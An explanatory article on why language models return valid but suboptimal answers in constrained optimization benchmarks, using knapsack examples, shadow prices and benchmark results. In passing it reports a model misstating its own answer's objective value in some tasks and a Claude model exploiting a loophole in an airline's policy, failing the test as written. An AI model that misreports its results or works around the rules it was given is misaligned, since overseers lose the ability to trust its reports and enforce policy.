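# Why capable AI models leave obvious value unclaimed in constrained optimization tasks

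## What counts as value left unclaimed?

Constrained optimization means making a quantity as large or as small as possible within a set of limits. A shop deciding what to stock with limited cash and an engineer designing a wing to a weight limit both face this problem. Mathematicians have studied the packing version, the knapsack problem, since at least 1897, and reliable computer methods exist for many other versions.

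People now also give constrained optimization problems to large language models. *AlgoWorlds* (Xu, Wang and Meng, 2026) tested seven leading models on 240 routing, dispatch and selection problems. The models usually followed every rule but usually missed the best available answer. We need a few terms to describe how much value such an answer leaves unclaimed and whether the model should have done better.

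A language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that writes its output one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. A tool call is output that requests an action from other software, such as running a calculation or looking up a price, and has the result sent back. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading the results. The harness is the software around the agent that supplies the tools, enforces the limits and controls when a run ends. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together, so either may be responsible for a poor result.

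### A sack that holds ten

Suppose a sack can carry 10 units of weight and there are four items. A weighs 6 and is worth 30. B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 24. D weighs 3 and is worth 9. The packer must take each item whole or leave it.

The objective is the quantity to maximize or minimize, here the total value in the sack. The weight limit is a constraint. An answer that breaks no constraint is feasible, and the best feasible answer is the optimum. Slack is the part of a limited resource that an answer leaves unused. The optimality gap is the difference between an answer's objective value and the optimum's, as a share of the optimum's value.

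A packer who takes only A has a feasible answer worth 30, with four units of capacity left. Adding D, which weighs three units, raises the value to 39. This is a free improvement because the packer doesn't have to remove anything to make it.

A common shortcut, the greedy method, also picks A and D. It ranks the items by value per unit of weight (5 for A, 4.8 for B and C, 3 for D) and goes down the list taking whatever fits. It takes A, skips B and C because neither fits any longer, and then takes D. The optimum is B and C, which weigh exactly ten and are worth 48. The greedy answer is worth 9 points less, a gap of 18.75%, although it leaves only one unit of capacity unused.

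A packer who has chosen A and D cannot get to B and C by adding an item. Swapping a single item does not help either, because only D fits in the space D leaves, and replacing A with B lowers the value to 33. To gain the missing nine points, the packer has to empty the sack and start again. Value that a packer can gain only by undoing part of the answer is a rearrangement loss. The packer who took A alone is missing 18 points and could gain nine by adding D, but the other nine require a different selection.

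An answer with no free improvement left can still be bad. In *Inclusion-wise extremal knapsack problems are (mostly) hard to approximate*, Ciccarelli, Furini and colleagues (2026) study packings to which no further item can be added, which they call maximal. They trace the idea to a scheduling puzzle in *The Lazy Bureaucrat Scheduling Problem* (Arkin, Bender and colleagues, 2018). A bureaucrat wants to do as little work as possible, but may not sit idle while there is a job he can do. If every job is available from the start of the day and due by its end, the sets of jobs that satisfy this rule are exactly the maximal packings.

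The four items are like jobs that take six, five, five and three hours in a ten-hour day. The bureaucrat does B and D in eight hours and then stops. He couldn't have added another job, since neither of the others fits into the remaining two hours, but B and D are together worth 33, which is 31.25% below the optimum.

### Slack and lost value

If the sack can carry twelve, the best choice is A with B (or A with C), which is worth 54 and weighs eleven. The one empty unit involves no loss here, whereas at a capacity of ten it came with a loss of nine points. Anyone who judges a model only by how much capacity it leaves unused will therefore mistake some perfect answers for poor ones and underestimate the loss in others.

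Some tasks have no leftovers to count. In one *AlgoWorlds* problem, the agent must choose one leg of a journey for each stage while keeping the total cost down. The route from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was complete and feasible, so its whole loss came from which legs it picked. The route had a shorter travel time than the optimal one, but much higher transfer costs put its total cost 63.3% above the optimum.

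Economists and operations researchers use shadow prices, or dual prices, as a more precise tool than slack. A resource's shadow price is how much one more unit of it would add to the best achievable objective. *Graphical Analysis* (Federgruen, 1997) gives the example of a factory that makes two models of shelf, S and LX. Its best plan is to make 1,900 S shelves and 650 LX shelves, for a profit of $653,250. Capacity to assemble one more S shelf would be worth $137.50. The extra shelf would bring in $260, but it would use the machine time for half an LX shelf, which would have brought in $122.50. The LX assembly line has room for 750 more shelves than the plan requires, so more capacity there is worth nothing.

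If the $260 is already net of the shelf's ordinary costs, the factory could afford to pay up to $137.50 for the extra unit on top of those costs. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns against reading a shadow price as the most one should pay for the unit in total.

The factory's problem is linear, meaning that every quantity can vary smoothly and that profit and resource use rise in proportion to output. In linear problems, slack guarantees a shadow price of zero, and intuitions about waste tend to come from such problems. The guarantee doesn't hold when items can't be divided, as the sack example shows when capacity rises one unit at a time.

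| Capacity | Best packing | Value | Slack | What one more unit would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A, D | 39 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | B, C | 48 | 0 | 6 |
| 11 | A, B | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | A, B | 54 | 1 | 3 |
| 13 | B, C, D | 57 | 0 | 6 |

At a capacity of eleven units the sack is full, and a further unit is worth nothing. At twelve, one unit is empty, but a further unit is worth three because B, C and D fit together in thirteen. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Applied Integer Programming*, note more generally that when quantities must be whole numbers, a resource can have a positive shadow price even if some of it is left over. Mukherjee and Chatterjee (2003), in *The Marginal Unit Shadow Price*, define a price for the next single step of a resource that grows only in whole steps. They show that it matches an older measure, the average shadow price, as long as the law of diminishing returns holds.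 It does not hold for the sack, where the tenth to fourteenth units add 9, 6, 0, 3 and 6, so a model that finds one extra unit useless can infer little about the value of the next.

### Two kinds of budget

Task resources, such as weight capacity, money and stock, are part of the problem. An agent also has a working budget of hours, tokens or tool calls that it may use to solve the problem. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction between an internal budget, which the model's own computation uses up, and an external one, which its actions commit. In the paper's warehouse simulation, an agent manages stock over 24 simulated weeks, under limits on cost, time and storage space. The simulated weeks are a task resource, but the minutes the agent takes to decide on an order come out of its working budget, so "the agent ran out of time" could refer to either.

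There can be good reasons to leave a task resource unused. The warehouse agent's objective is cash, so it has to recoup what it spends on stock, and extra stock takes up space that something else may need. The sack can also be best left partly empty if, for example, a carrier charges 4.8 for each unit of weight. B and C then only break even, D loses money, and A clears 1.2, so the optimum is A alone, with four units empty. The same packing looked the laziest when weight was free. An observer has to know whether the objective rewards using less before calling the empty space a loss.

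Using more of a working budget nearly always has a real downside, since computation costs money and somebody is usually waiting. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined runs in which agents improve a piece of code or research over several hours. It distinguishes the time the benchmark allots from the time the agent works. On one benchmark, the two models that stopped earliest were the bottom two of seven by points gained per unit of time allotted, but the top two by points gained per unit of time worked. The second measure favors short runs, because progress tends to slow as a run goes on, but a buyer who pays by the hour might reasonably prefer it.

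Nobody knows the optimum for most tasks of this length, so Zheng and colleagues cannot compute an optimality gap. They instead use headroom, which is the distance between a run's best score so far and a level that other runs on the same task have reached. They decide when an agent should stop by weighing the chance that the next stretch of work brings an improvement, the likely size of that improvement (which grows with headroom), and the value of the time spent. A one-in-ten chance of gaining 20 points is worth two points on average. If the time is worth less than that, the agent should continue. If it is worth more, and the prospects will only get worse, the agent should stop, however much of its allotted time remains.

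Using the whole budget does not mean the answer is good either. *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, reports that some agents quit after minimal exploration and others worked until the limit without submitting anything. On an aircraft-design task in *OWE-Bench* (2026), some agents continued past their best design and submitted a worse one. Time still had value on that benchmark. *OWE-Bench* also compared one long run with the better of two shorter ones, and the shorter runs did not win on any task. A comparison like this is needed to show that unused hours had value, because the number of hours left does not show it.

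### When is a better option obvious?

A measured gap shows that the model overlooked something obvious only if the better option was visible to the model, someone wanted it, and it was easy to find.

An observer usually has the whole problem on one page, but the agents in *AlgoWorlds* start with only the question and have to collect the data through tool calls that use up a fixed allowance. In the fleet-dispatch problems, the agent assigns jobs to vehicles, and separate tools provide the job loads, the route prices and the fixed cost of using each vehicle. An agent that never looks up the fixed costs may choose the cheapest route for every job and be unable to tell that it has sent out too many vehicles. Xu and colleagues therefore record whether each run gathered enough information to work out the optimum. If it didn't, the agent failed to collect the data it needed. In the transit example,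 GPT-5.6 Sol had enough information but failed to use it correctly.

Whether anyone wanted the better option depends on the request. A alone fully answers a request for "a set of items that fits", but not a request for the most valuable set. Even a written objective can miss what people care about. Anthropic describes a customer-service test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while handling a flight booking. The model failed the test as written but got the user a better result. A model may also take the first option that meets some standard, which is known as satisficing, or its designers may want it to pursue goals only to a limited degree, which is known as mild optimization.

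Some better options take much more work to find than others. A packer can check for a free improvement by seeing whether the lightest item left out would fit. Checking for a better rearrangement is harder. Four items allow 16 selections, which can be checked by hand, but forty items allow about a trillion. A method called dynamic programming avoids listing them all by building a table of the best value for every smaller capacity. The amount of computation grows with the number of items times the capacity, which comes to about forty table entries for the sack above.

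A packer can also quickly calculate how much value might be missing. If the items could be cut up, the best load would be all of A and four fifths of B, worth 49.2, and no packing of whole items can beat that. An answer of 39 is far enough below this bound to be suspicious. Every value in the example is a multiple of three, and the next multiple after 48 is 51, so an answer of 48 can't be improved. Branch and bound, which McCarl and Spreen describe as the most widely used general method for whole-number problems, uses bounds like this one to rule out large groups of answers at once. The method often reaches a nearly optimal answer quickly and then spends a long time proving that nothing better exists.

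On a large problem, the last percent of value may not be obvious to anyone, so a model that misses it hasn't blundered. What counts as obvious also depends on the model's tools. An agent that can run code can fill in a table of a few thousand entries in a moment, but a model answering only in text has to do the same sums token by token, so missing a better arrangement is a less serious failure for it.

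## How often do models return a valid answer that is not the best one?

On *AlgoWorlds*, the strongest models return a valid but suboptimal answer in nearly six runs out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a valid answer, one that broke no rule, in 97.50% of its runs and the optimal answer in 38.19%, so its answer was valid but suboptimal in about 59%. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were 96.25%, 38.61% and 58%. Across all seven models, the share of valid but suboptimal answers ranged from 40% to 68%. A low share doesn't always mean better performance. Qwen 3.5 Plus had one of the lowest, at 43%, mainly because half of its answers broke a rule.

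Calculating these rates requires knowing the true optimum. Xu and colleagues generated 120 problems from ten families and required two separately written solvers to find the same unique optimum for each. Solvers are programs that search systematically and can prove that an answer is the best one. Each problem had two versions with the same data arranged differently, for a total of 240 environments. Every model attempted each environment three times in its reasoning mode, in which it writes out its working before answering. The models could not run code or call a solver.

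Sol found the optimum on all three attempts in 81 of the 240 environments and never found it in 135, so bad luck explains little of its record. Opus's tiny lead over Sol is not meaningful, because Opus's own rate of finding the optimum varied between 33.3% and 42.1% across trials.

Slightly older models, working without tools, broke rules far more often. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 problems, 20 from each of ten business domains, giving each problem in a single prompt and asking for a complete answer in one reply. An answer counted as optimal if its value was within 0.1% of the optimum proved by Gurobi, a commercial solver. GPT-5.2-pro did best, with an optimal answer in 30.5% of tasks, a valid but worse answer in 34.5%, and an invalid or unreadable one in 35%. Across all six models, 22 answers were unreadable, and in 18 of those the model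 had used its whole output allowance on reasoning.

Tso and colleagues conclude that obeying the constraints is the main difficulty, whereas the leading models in *AlgoWorlds* almost always obey them. The two tests differ in models, tools and problem types, so comparing them can't show whether newer models follow rules better. Valid answers missed the optimum at similar rates in both tests, 68% (442 of 647) in *ConstraintBench* and about 60% for Sol and Opus in *AlgoWorlds*. Obeying constraints and finding the optimum also seem to be separate skills. GPT-5.2-pro found the optimum more often than GPT-5.2 (30.5% against 21%) but gave hardly any more valid answers (65% against 64%).

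### Trips and coupons

*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a task closer to everyday use, planning trips to US national parks. OpenAI's GPT-5 played the customer, who had firm requirements, such as dates and a spending limit, and something to optimize, such as the lowest price or the most features from a wish list. The agent had to learn these through conversation and search a database of more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers.

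In this test, a plan is acceptable if it is feasible, and it only has to rank near the top of all feasible plans to count as "optimal". The researchers listed all the feasible plans by exhaustive search. Leading models produced acceptable plans in 70–90% of tasks and optimal ones in 20–60%. Qin and colleagues put the gap at about 20 percentage points for every model, even though the customers had explicitly asked for the cheapest trip or the most amenities.

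The gap between returning a feasible plan and returning one near the top depends heavily on how "near the top" is defined. Claude Sonnet 4 returned a feasible plan in 67.9% of tasks, averaged over five runs. Its plan was in the top fifth in 52.6% of tasks, the top tenth in 40.5% and the top twentieth in 33.7%, so the gap could be 15, 27 or 34 points. Rank also doesn't measure how much money is lost, since the fiftieth-best plan might cost $2 more than the best one or $200 more. An agent that picked randomly among feasible plans would land in the top tenth about 10% of the time, ignoring ties. Sonnet 4 did so in about 60% of the cases where its plan was feasible, so it was clearly optimizing to some extent. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the top tenth in 57% of all tasks, and in 66% when it could write code.

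Models also miss options that are much easier to find than the cheapest of thousands of trips. In *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), agents had to fill a shopping basket and apply the best legal combination of five or six coupons, which allow at most 64 combinations. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 chose a legal combination in 96.6% of the 291 tasks and the best one for its basket in 94.2%. With reasoning off, it chose a legal combination in 88.3% and the best one in 39.2%, so in about half of all tasks its coupons were allowed but saved less than they could have. Most other models also did better with reasoning on, but Qwen3.6-27B did much worse, finding the best combination in 27.1% of tasks with reasoning and 64.3% without.

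GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is the newest model in any of these tests, and current models may do better.

### How far below the best?

A count of missed optima doesn't distinguish near misses from large ones. In *ConstraintBench*, the size of the miss varies by domain. The table pools the six models, and the last column gives the median optimality gap among feasible answers.

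| Domain | Feasible | Optimal | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 0.0% | 9.41% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 56.7% | 0.03% |
| Order fulfillment | 79.2% | 10.8% | 1.16% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% | 34.2% | 1.32% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 42.5% | 0.00% |
| Portfolio | 66.7% | 10.0% | 1.11% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 0.0% | 9.85% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% | 14.2% | 0.00% |
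| Project planning | 8.3% | 2.5% | 4.35% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0.0% | 7.04% (one answer) |

In production mix, where a firm decides how many units of each product to make, a typical valid answer is almost as good as the best one. In portfolio and order fulfillment, most valid answers miss the optimum, but typically by only about 1%. Results are worse in vehicle routing and facility location. GPT-5.2 produced valid routes in 80% of vehicle routing tasks, but none were optimal. GPT-5.2-pro gave valid answers to all 20 facility location problems, but again none were optimal, and no model came closer than 0.80% to the optimum in that domain.

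Part of the gap in facility location may come from the benchmark. The published formula lets several facilities share one customer's demand, while the sample prompt says that exactly one center must serve each dealership. If the solver could split a customer's demand and the models could not, the solver's cost may be lower than any permitted answer could achieve. That would not explain vehicle routing, where the typical gap is just as large.

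Models do not reliably report how well they have done. GPT-5.2-pro misstated the objective value of its answer in 22 of 200 tasks, with a median error of 13.7%. An agent that uses its own total to decide whether to keep working could easily stop too soon.

Xu and colleagues instead score an answer by how much of the distance it covers between a fixed, weaker reference answer, which scores zero, and the optimum, which scores 100. Sol averaged 75. Its feasible but suboptimal answers typically covered nearly four fifths of the distance. These scores can't be converted into optimality gaps, because the reference answer may be slightly or much worse than the optimum.

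On larger problems, Sol missed the best answer only a little more often, but it missed by much more. Between the easiest and hardest of the four levels, its rate of optimal answers fell from 42.2% to 36.7%, while its average score fell from 87.8 to 61.7. The number of steps the exact solvers needed rose roughly five hundredfold over the same range.

### When the agent had all the data

Xu and colleagues counted a run as having enough information if its tool responses contained a set of facts sufficient to reconstruct the problem. Sol gathered enough information in 89.86% of runs. Of those runs, 41.6% ended at the optimum, 56.3% ended with a feasible but worse answer, and 2.1% failed in some other way. Opus gathered enough information in 81.5% of runs and found the optimum in 36.3% of those.

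The test is strict, because an agent may not need every price to see which choice is best. In an average trial, Opus found the optimum in about 21 environments without collecting a complete set of facts. Passing the test shows only that the facts appeared in the tool responses, and the model may still have misread or ignored them. But it does rule out missing information as the explanation for a suboptimal answer in more than half of Sol's informed runs.

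In travel planning, by contrast, Qin and colleagues attribute the problem to agents looking at too few options. In one trial conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest five-day trip any time in August, and Claude Sonnet 4 searched only two dates. The two findings are compatible. An *AlgoWorlds* agent can collect all the relevant information within its allowance, as Sol did with an average of 57 tool calls, but no travel-planning agent can read 67,000 flight offers one by one.

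Sol's transit route, which scored 63.3% above the optimum, came from an informed run. A route's score in that family, where lower is better, is the sum of the travel times of its legs plus a penalty for each pair of consecutive legs. The penalty depends on the two lines and the direction of the change. An artificial rule also gives each leg a number and requires the sum of the numbers along the route to leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed figure.

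An invented example, without the remainder rule, illustrates the difficulty. The first leg of a trip takes 10 units of time on Red or 12 on Blue. The second takes 10 on Green or 11 on Blue. Changing lines between legs adds 15. Picking the faster line for each leg gives Red then Green, for a total of 35. Switching only the first leg to Blue raises the total to 37, and switching only the second raises it to 36, but switching both lowers it to 23. A planner who tests one change at a time will conclude that 35 is the best total, although it is 52% too high.

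The exact method avoids the trap by keeping several unfinished routes. At each stage it records the route with the lowest total so far for every combination of last line and running remainder. It keeps Blue after the first stage, even though Blue is slower, because Blue ends on a different line from Red and continuing from there may add less to the total. Sol's route was quick, but its transfers added a lot to the total, as one would expect if Sol chose fast legs first and accepted whatever transfers they required. The route alone isn't enough to confirm that Sol worked that way.

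### Slack or rearrangement?

Sol's results vary so much between families that its overall average describes hardly any of them. The score in the last column runs from zero at the reference answer to 100 at the optimum.

| Family in *AlgoWorlds* | What ties the choices together | Sol optimal | Sol's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket Assembly | Tickets must cover each item exactly once | 100.0% | 100.0 |
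| Station Siting | A cap on one type of site; rewards for pairs of zones | 98.6% | 99.9 |
| Fleet Dispatch | Vehicle capacity; a fixed cost per vehicle used | 94.4% | 98.6 |
| Authorization Planning | Handoff costs; remainder rule; limits on what may follow what | 72.2% | 75.6 |
| Sequential Matching | Handoff costs between successive matches | 6.9% | 95.7 |
| Migration Portfolio | Shared support costs that interact | 6.9% | 67.2 |
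| Transit Routing | Transfer costs; remainder rule | 1.4% | 77.1 |
| Machine Layout | Distances between every pair of linked machines | 1.4% | 56.1 |
| Series Portfolio | Bonuses and penalties for combinations of titles | 0.0% | 34.5 |
| Evidence-Joined Routing | Remainder rule along a path | 0.0% | 45.2 |

Sol does very well on the two families with a capacity limit and badly on most of those where the value of one choice depends on its neighbors. The evidence that models can handle limits but not interactions is still weaker than the table suggests. Station Siting has pairwise rewards as well as a cap. Authorization Planning and Transit Routing both have costs between successive steps and a remainder rule, but Sol solved 72.2% of Authorization Planning and 1.4% of Transit Routing. Facility location in *ConstraintBench* resembles Fleet Dispatch, with capacities and a fixed cost for each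 site opened, and none of the older models reached its optimum. Computational difficulty does not explain the results any better. The exact method for Basket Assembly can take exponentially longer as the number of items grows, while the method for Transit Routing scales much more gently.

In Station Siting, each problem has only one optimum, and it always uses the full number of capped sites, so Sol must have filled the cap, leaving no slack in it, in at least 98.6% of its runs. In Transit Routing, Sequential Matching, Machine Layout and Series Portfolio, every complete answer has the same number of parts, such as one leg per stage or one slot per machine. Nothing can be added to such an answer, so all the value Sol lost there was rearrangement loss.

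The older results fit this pattern too. In production mix problems, where unused capacity could mean lost profit, the median gap was 0.03%. In facility location problems, the most common violation was exceeding the budget by opening slightly too many sites. So when strong models lose a lot of value in these benchmarks, they usually seem to have made a full set of wrong choices rather than left choices unmade.

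The models had few chances to make the other mistake, though, which is leaving useful capacity unused. Station Siting is the only family in *AlgoWorlds* with a cap that is always worth filling. In Fleet Dispatch, leaving a vehicle in the garage saves its fixed cost, so unused capacity may reflect good planning. Qwen 3.5 Plus never found the optimum in Station Siting, and DeepSeek V4 Pro found it in 8.3% of runs. Either model could have left the cap unfilled or filled it with the wrong sites.

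### How much of the budget do models spend?

The three main benchmarks score the objective and do not report how much money or capacity an answer leaves unused. That figure would be misleading for many of their tasks, such as finding the cheapest trip under $2,200, where a better answer leaves more money unspent.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a purchasing task in which leftover money had no value. Each agent had a budget, a price list of product bundles and 100 attempts to find the best purchase plan, with feedback after each attempt. On the hardest version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.6 out of 100, meaning that its plans delivered about 45% less value than the optimum on average, and GPT-4o scored 9. Both models are now old. The scores don't separate losses from unspent money from losses from buying the wrong bundles.

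The shopping study by Li and colleagues comes closest to checking for unspent money. Some of its customers ask to spend "around" a certain sum, which the benchmark turns into a range with a minimum and a maximum. Across all tasks, including those with only a maximum, the final bill met the customer's budget 54% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. The failures include both bills that were too low and bills that were too high. A bill below the minimum isn't necessarily a loss either. Someone who wants to spend around 500 yuan on dinner and gets a 350-yuan one may have missed better dishes or may be pleased, and the benchmark's budget check doesn't measure which.

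Figures on how much of their working budget models use are easier to find. Agents in *AlgoWorlds* used between 66.5% and 83% of their data-lookup allowance, depending on the model. Higher use had no simple relationship with better answers. Sol averaged 448 units per run but only 324 in the runs that reached the optimum, perhaps because the problem families it can solve need fewer lookups. *ZEBRA* (2026) examines how a model divides a fixed budget among the phases of a programming job. Two phases used only 40% and 55% of their allocation, while others ran short.

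*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) charges agents units from a budget for each tool they use to answer questions. On questions that tools with low charges could settle, it set budgets of 90, 240 and 480 units. GPT-5.4 spent an average of 34, 62 and 90 units, so the share of the budget it used fell from 38% to 19%. A Claude Sonnet model spent 122, 161 and 191, and a Gemini model spent 116, 191 and 248. Both exceeded the smallest budget and left at least 48% of the largest unspent. The unspent units were no loss on these questions, because the tools with low charges provided enough evidence.

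GPT-5.4 was just as sparing with its budget on a second set of questions, even though they required an expensive research tool. Reaching the answer took about 322 units. With a budget of 370 units, GPT-5.4 used the tool in one of 115 runs, and with 644 units, in three. In most runs it called no tools. The Gemini model made the opposite mistake on the easy questions, using the expensive tool in 19.4% of runs once the budget was large enough.

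## Are errors in arithmetic and search to blame?

Errors in arithmetic and search could explain nearly everything one older model missed on small packing problems. In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o tried 150 knapsack problems with 4 to 24 items. It found the best packing in about half of them when it worked step by step in text. When it only had to restate each problem for a solver and report the result, it got 98.7% right in one format and 89.3% in another. GPT-4o's errors evidently came from working out the answers rather than from misreading the problems.

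Using a solver removes arithmetic errors, incomplete searches and stopping at a good-enough answer all at once, so the comparison doesn't show how the model went wrong.

### Packing a sack in text

A model that can't run code has to write out its calculation, and every number it writes affects what it writes next. The sack from earlier holds 10 units, and the items are A (weight 6, value 30), B and C (weight 5 and value 24 each) and D (weight 3, value 9). A model might rank the items by value per unit of weight, keep a running total as it packs A and D, try a swap or two, and see no gain. It would then give an answer worth 39, although B and C together are worth 48.

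The ranking rule fails here, but it usually works well. Duchnowski and colleagues found that it solves 75.3% of their random knapsacks, while GPT-4o, working step by step, solved 48% to 50%. GPT-4o would have done better by just applying the rule, so it must have used a worse rule or made mistakes. On 150 other knapsacks, which the researchers picked because the ranking rule fails on them, GPT-4o solved only 15% to 18%. They take the drop as evidence that models mostly pack greedily, but GPT-4o can't have followed the ranking every time, since it would then have solved none of the 150.

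A model can also commit itself to a bad rule by writing it down. In the programming-contest tests of *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), the prompt required GPT-4o to write its plan before coding. It often chose a greedy rule that is provably wrong for the problem, and its code then seemed to follow the plan.

Swapping items fixes little of this unless the model tries a great many swaps. With 12 items in the sack and 12 outside, there are 144 ways to exchange one item for another and 4,356 ways to exchange two for two, so a model that tests five swaps has checked only a small fraction of them.

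This procedure doesn't prove that a packing can't be improved, as a completed dynamic-programming table would. One of the problems in *LLM Complexity* (2026) has five items and a capacity of 26, so the table has about 130 entries. The best packing uses only 19 units and is worth 34. The ranking rule finds that packing immediately, but without the table a model would have no proof that the seven empty units couldn't be used to increase the value.

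### Two opposite slips

Suppose the model adds the weights of A and D and gets 11 instead of 9. The pair seems too heavy, so the model answers A alone, which is valid but leaves four units empty and is worth 30. Now suppose it adds A and B and gets 10 instead of 11. The pair seems to fit and is worth 54, more than any legal packing, so the model chooses it, but any checker that adds up the weights will reject this answer.

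Someone who studies only the accepted answers will find underfilled knapsacks but no overfilled ones, so the model will look cautious even if it made errors in both directions equally often.

Addition errors can make a total too high or too low. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and give only the answer. Many errors came from carrying a one when a column added up to 9, or failing to carry when it added up to 10. In small numbers, the first mistake turns 36 + 43 into eighty-something and the second turns 36 + 44 into seventy-something. A model writes the leading digit first, so it has to anticipate the carry. Carrying mistakes and misaligned digits together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Packing problems involve much shorter numbers, and models usually write out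 their working, so these errors should be rarer there. Nothing in these results suggests that addition errors by themselves make models too cautious.

An error in adding up *value* never breaks a rule. In the sack example, if the model adds the values of B and C to 38 instead of 48, it keeps A and D, which fit but are worth less. Errors in weight can produce overfull answers, and searching can make these more common. A model that compares many packings and keeps the one that looks most valuable will tend to pick packings whose weight it has understated, as with A and B.

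### Does checking leave only the cautious errors?

If a model overestimates and underestimates weights equally often, the number of overfull answers roughly indicates how many underfilled answers those errors cause. When GPT-4o worked step by step without an example, 2% of its answers were overfull and 44% were valid but suboptimal. With a worked example, the figures were 14% and 35%. On *AlgoWorlds*, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never broke a rule but usually missed the optimum. Weight errors alone are unlikely to produce such lopsided results. They could if the models recheck their totals before answering, because rechecking a chosen packing catches excess weight but doesn't restore an item left out by mistake. Otherwise, most of the value lost in valid answers must have other causes, such as misjudged values or an incomplete search.

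Duchnowski and colleagues also ran an inverted version of each problem, which offers a second test. The packer must take items weighing *at least* a given amount while keeping their total value as low as possible. Taking too little breaks the weight requirement in this version, but in the normal task it still gives a valid answer, so the error is easy to miss.

| Model and method | Task | Best answer | Valid but worse | Broke a rule |
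|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering at once | Normal | 22.7% | 68.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | Inverted | 27.3% | 23.3% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | Normal | 48.0% | 44.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | Inverted | 50.7% | 42.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Normal | 62.7% | 37.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Inverted | 67.3% | 0.0% | 32.7% |

(The remaining answers were unreadable.)

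When GPT-4o answered immediately, it tended to take too little in both tasks. Caution doesn't explain this, because a cautious model would take extra when it had to reach a minimum, and GPT-4o fell short of the minimum about half the time. It may have been biased toward short lists. When it worked step by step, this tendency nearly disappeared, and most failures in both tasks were valid but suboptimal answers, as expected from a model that satisfies the constraint but searches badly.

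DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, appears to take far too little in the knapsack problems, probably because it often ran out of tokens. The researchers read 100 of its unsuccessful text answers across their three types of problem, and 93 had hit the token limit before settling on a solution. If the grader treated an unfinished knapsack answer as an empty or nearly empty sack, it would produce this pattern, because an empty sack is within any weight limit and below any minimum.

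### The right pattern with the wrong total

More recent models often identify the right method but still make arithmetic errors. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to divide a fixed amount of transmission power among radio channels to maximize the total data carried. Each channel has a floor, f, which is higher when the channel is noisier or weaker. A channel that receives power x carries log₂(1 + x/f) units of data, so each extra unit of power adds less data than the one before.

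Engineers solve this problem by water-filling, which treats the floors as an uneven riverbed and the power as water poured over it. The water settles at one level, and each channel gets the depth of water above its floor, or nothing if its floor is above the surface. This division is best because the gain from a little more power is proportional to 1/(f + x). If one channel's surface were higher than another's, moving power from the higher to the lower would raise the total.

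With floors of 1, 2 and 6 and five units of power, the water level is 4. The channels get 3, 2 and 0 units of power and carry 3 units of data in total. An equal split would carry 2.64 units, and giving all the power to the best channel would carry 2.58. Leaving power unused always reduces the total, so this problem is useful for finding silent errors.

Guo and Bereyhi print part of one o4-mini answer for 150 channels and a budget of 60. The allocation follows the water-filling pattern but adds up to 60.4482, so it is invalid. The four nonzero amounts shown are all too high by about 0.0045. This would be consistent with o4-mini using the right method but setting the water level slightly too high, perhaps after a single addition error.

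The model set the level too high, which made the whole answer unusable. If it had set the level too low by the same margin, the answer would have passed. It would have left about 0.45 units of power unused, or 0.75% of the budget, and lost at most 0.75% of the achievable total, because the last units of power add the least. The unused power would have looked like a small safety margin.

The models failed more often on larger problems, and the most common failures were visible. In a single attempt, o4-mini gave valid answers to about half of the 30 problems with 90 channels. From 100 channels upward, it often returned a list with the wrong number of entries. Gemini gave valid answers to more than half of the problems up to 170 channels, but found no optimal answers from 190 onward. Small error rates add up quickly over lists this long. A model with an independent 1% chance of error at each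 addition gets a sum of 20 terms right about 82% of the time, and a sum of 150 terms about 22% of the time. Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors behave much like independent errors.

In another task, Gemini had to find the point closest to a target among the points that exactly satisfied an equation. Given up to five attempts, it found a valid answer 93.3% of the time with 30 variables, but only 13.3% of the time with 60. Most of its valid answers were optimal, so arithmetic errors in this task mainly led to invalid answers and seldom to valid but suboptimal ones.

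### More places to look

A model can add perfectly and still lose value by committing to choices too early. In *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) had small models fill a knapsack one item at a time and told them to stop only when nothing more would fit. If a model follows this instruction, no free improvement remains, so any value it loses is rearrangement loss, which can be recovered only by replacing items already chosen.

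In the four-item sack, a model that starts with A can reach at most 39, however well it chooses afterward, while a model that starts with B can still reach 48. The model has to choose its first item before it can see the consequences, and A looks better on both value and value per unit of weight.

In a version of the task that took exactly four additions, Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, gave a valid packing in 12.2% of attempts and the best one in 0.8%, so most of its failures were visible as invalid packings. Training that rewarded only the finished packing raised these rates to 24.3% and 2.0%. Training that scored each addition by the best packing still reachable, and ranked the alternatives, raised them to 23.1% and 10.5%. The two trained models stayed within the limit about equally often, but the second found the best packing about five times as often, so choosing well had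 improved separately from staying within the limit.

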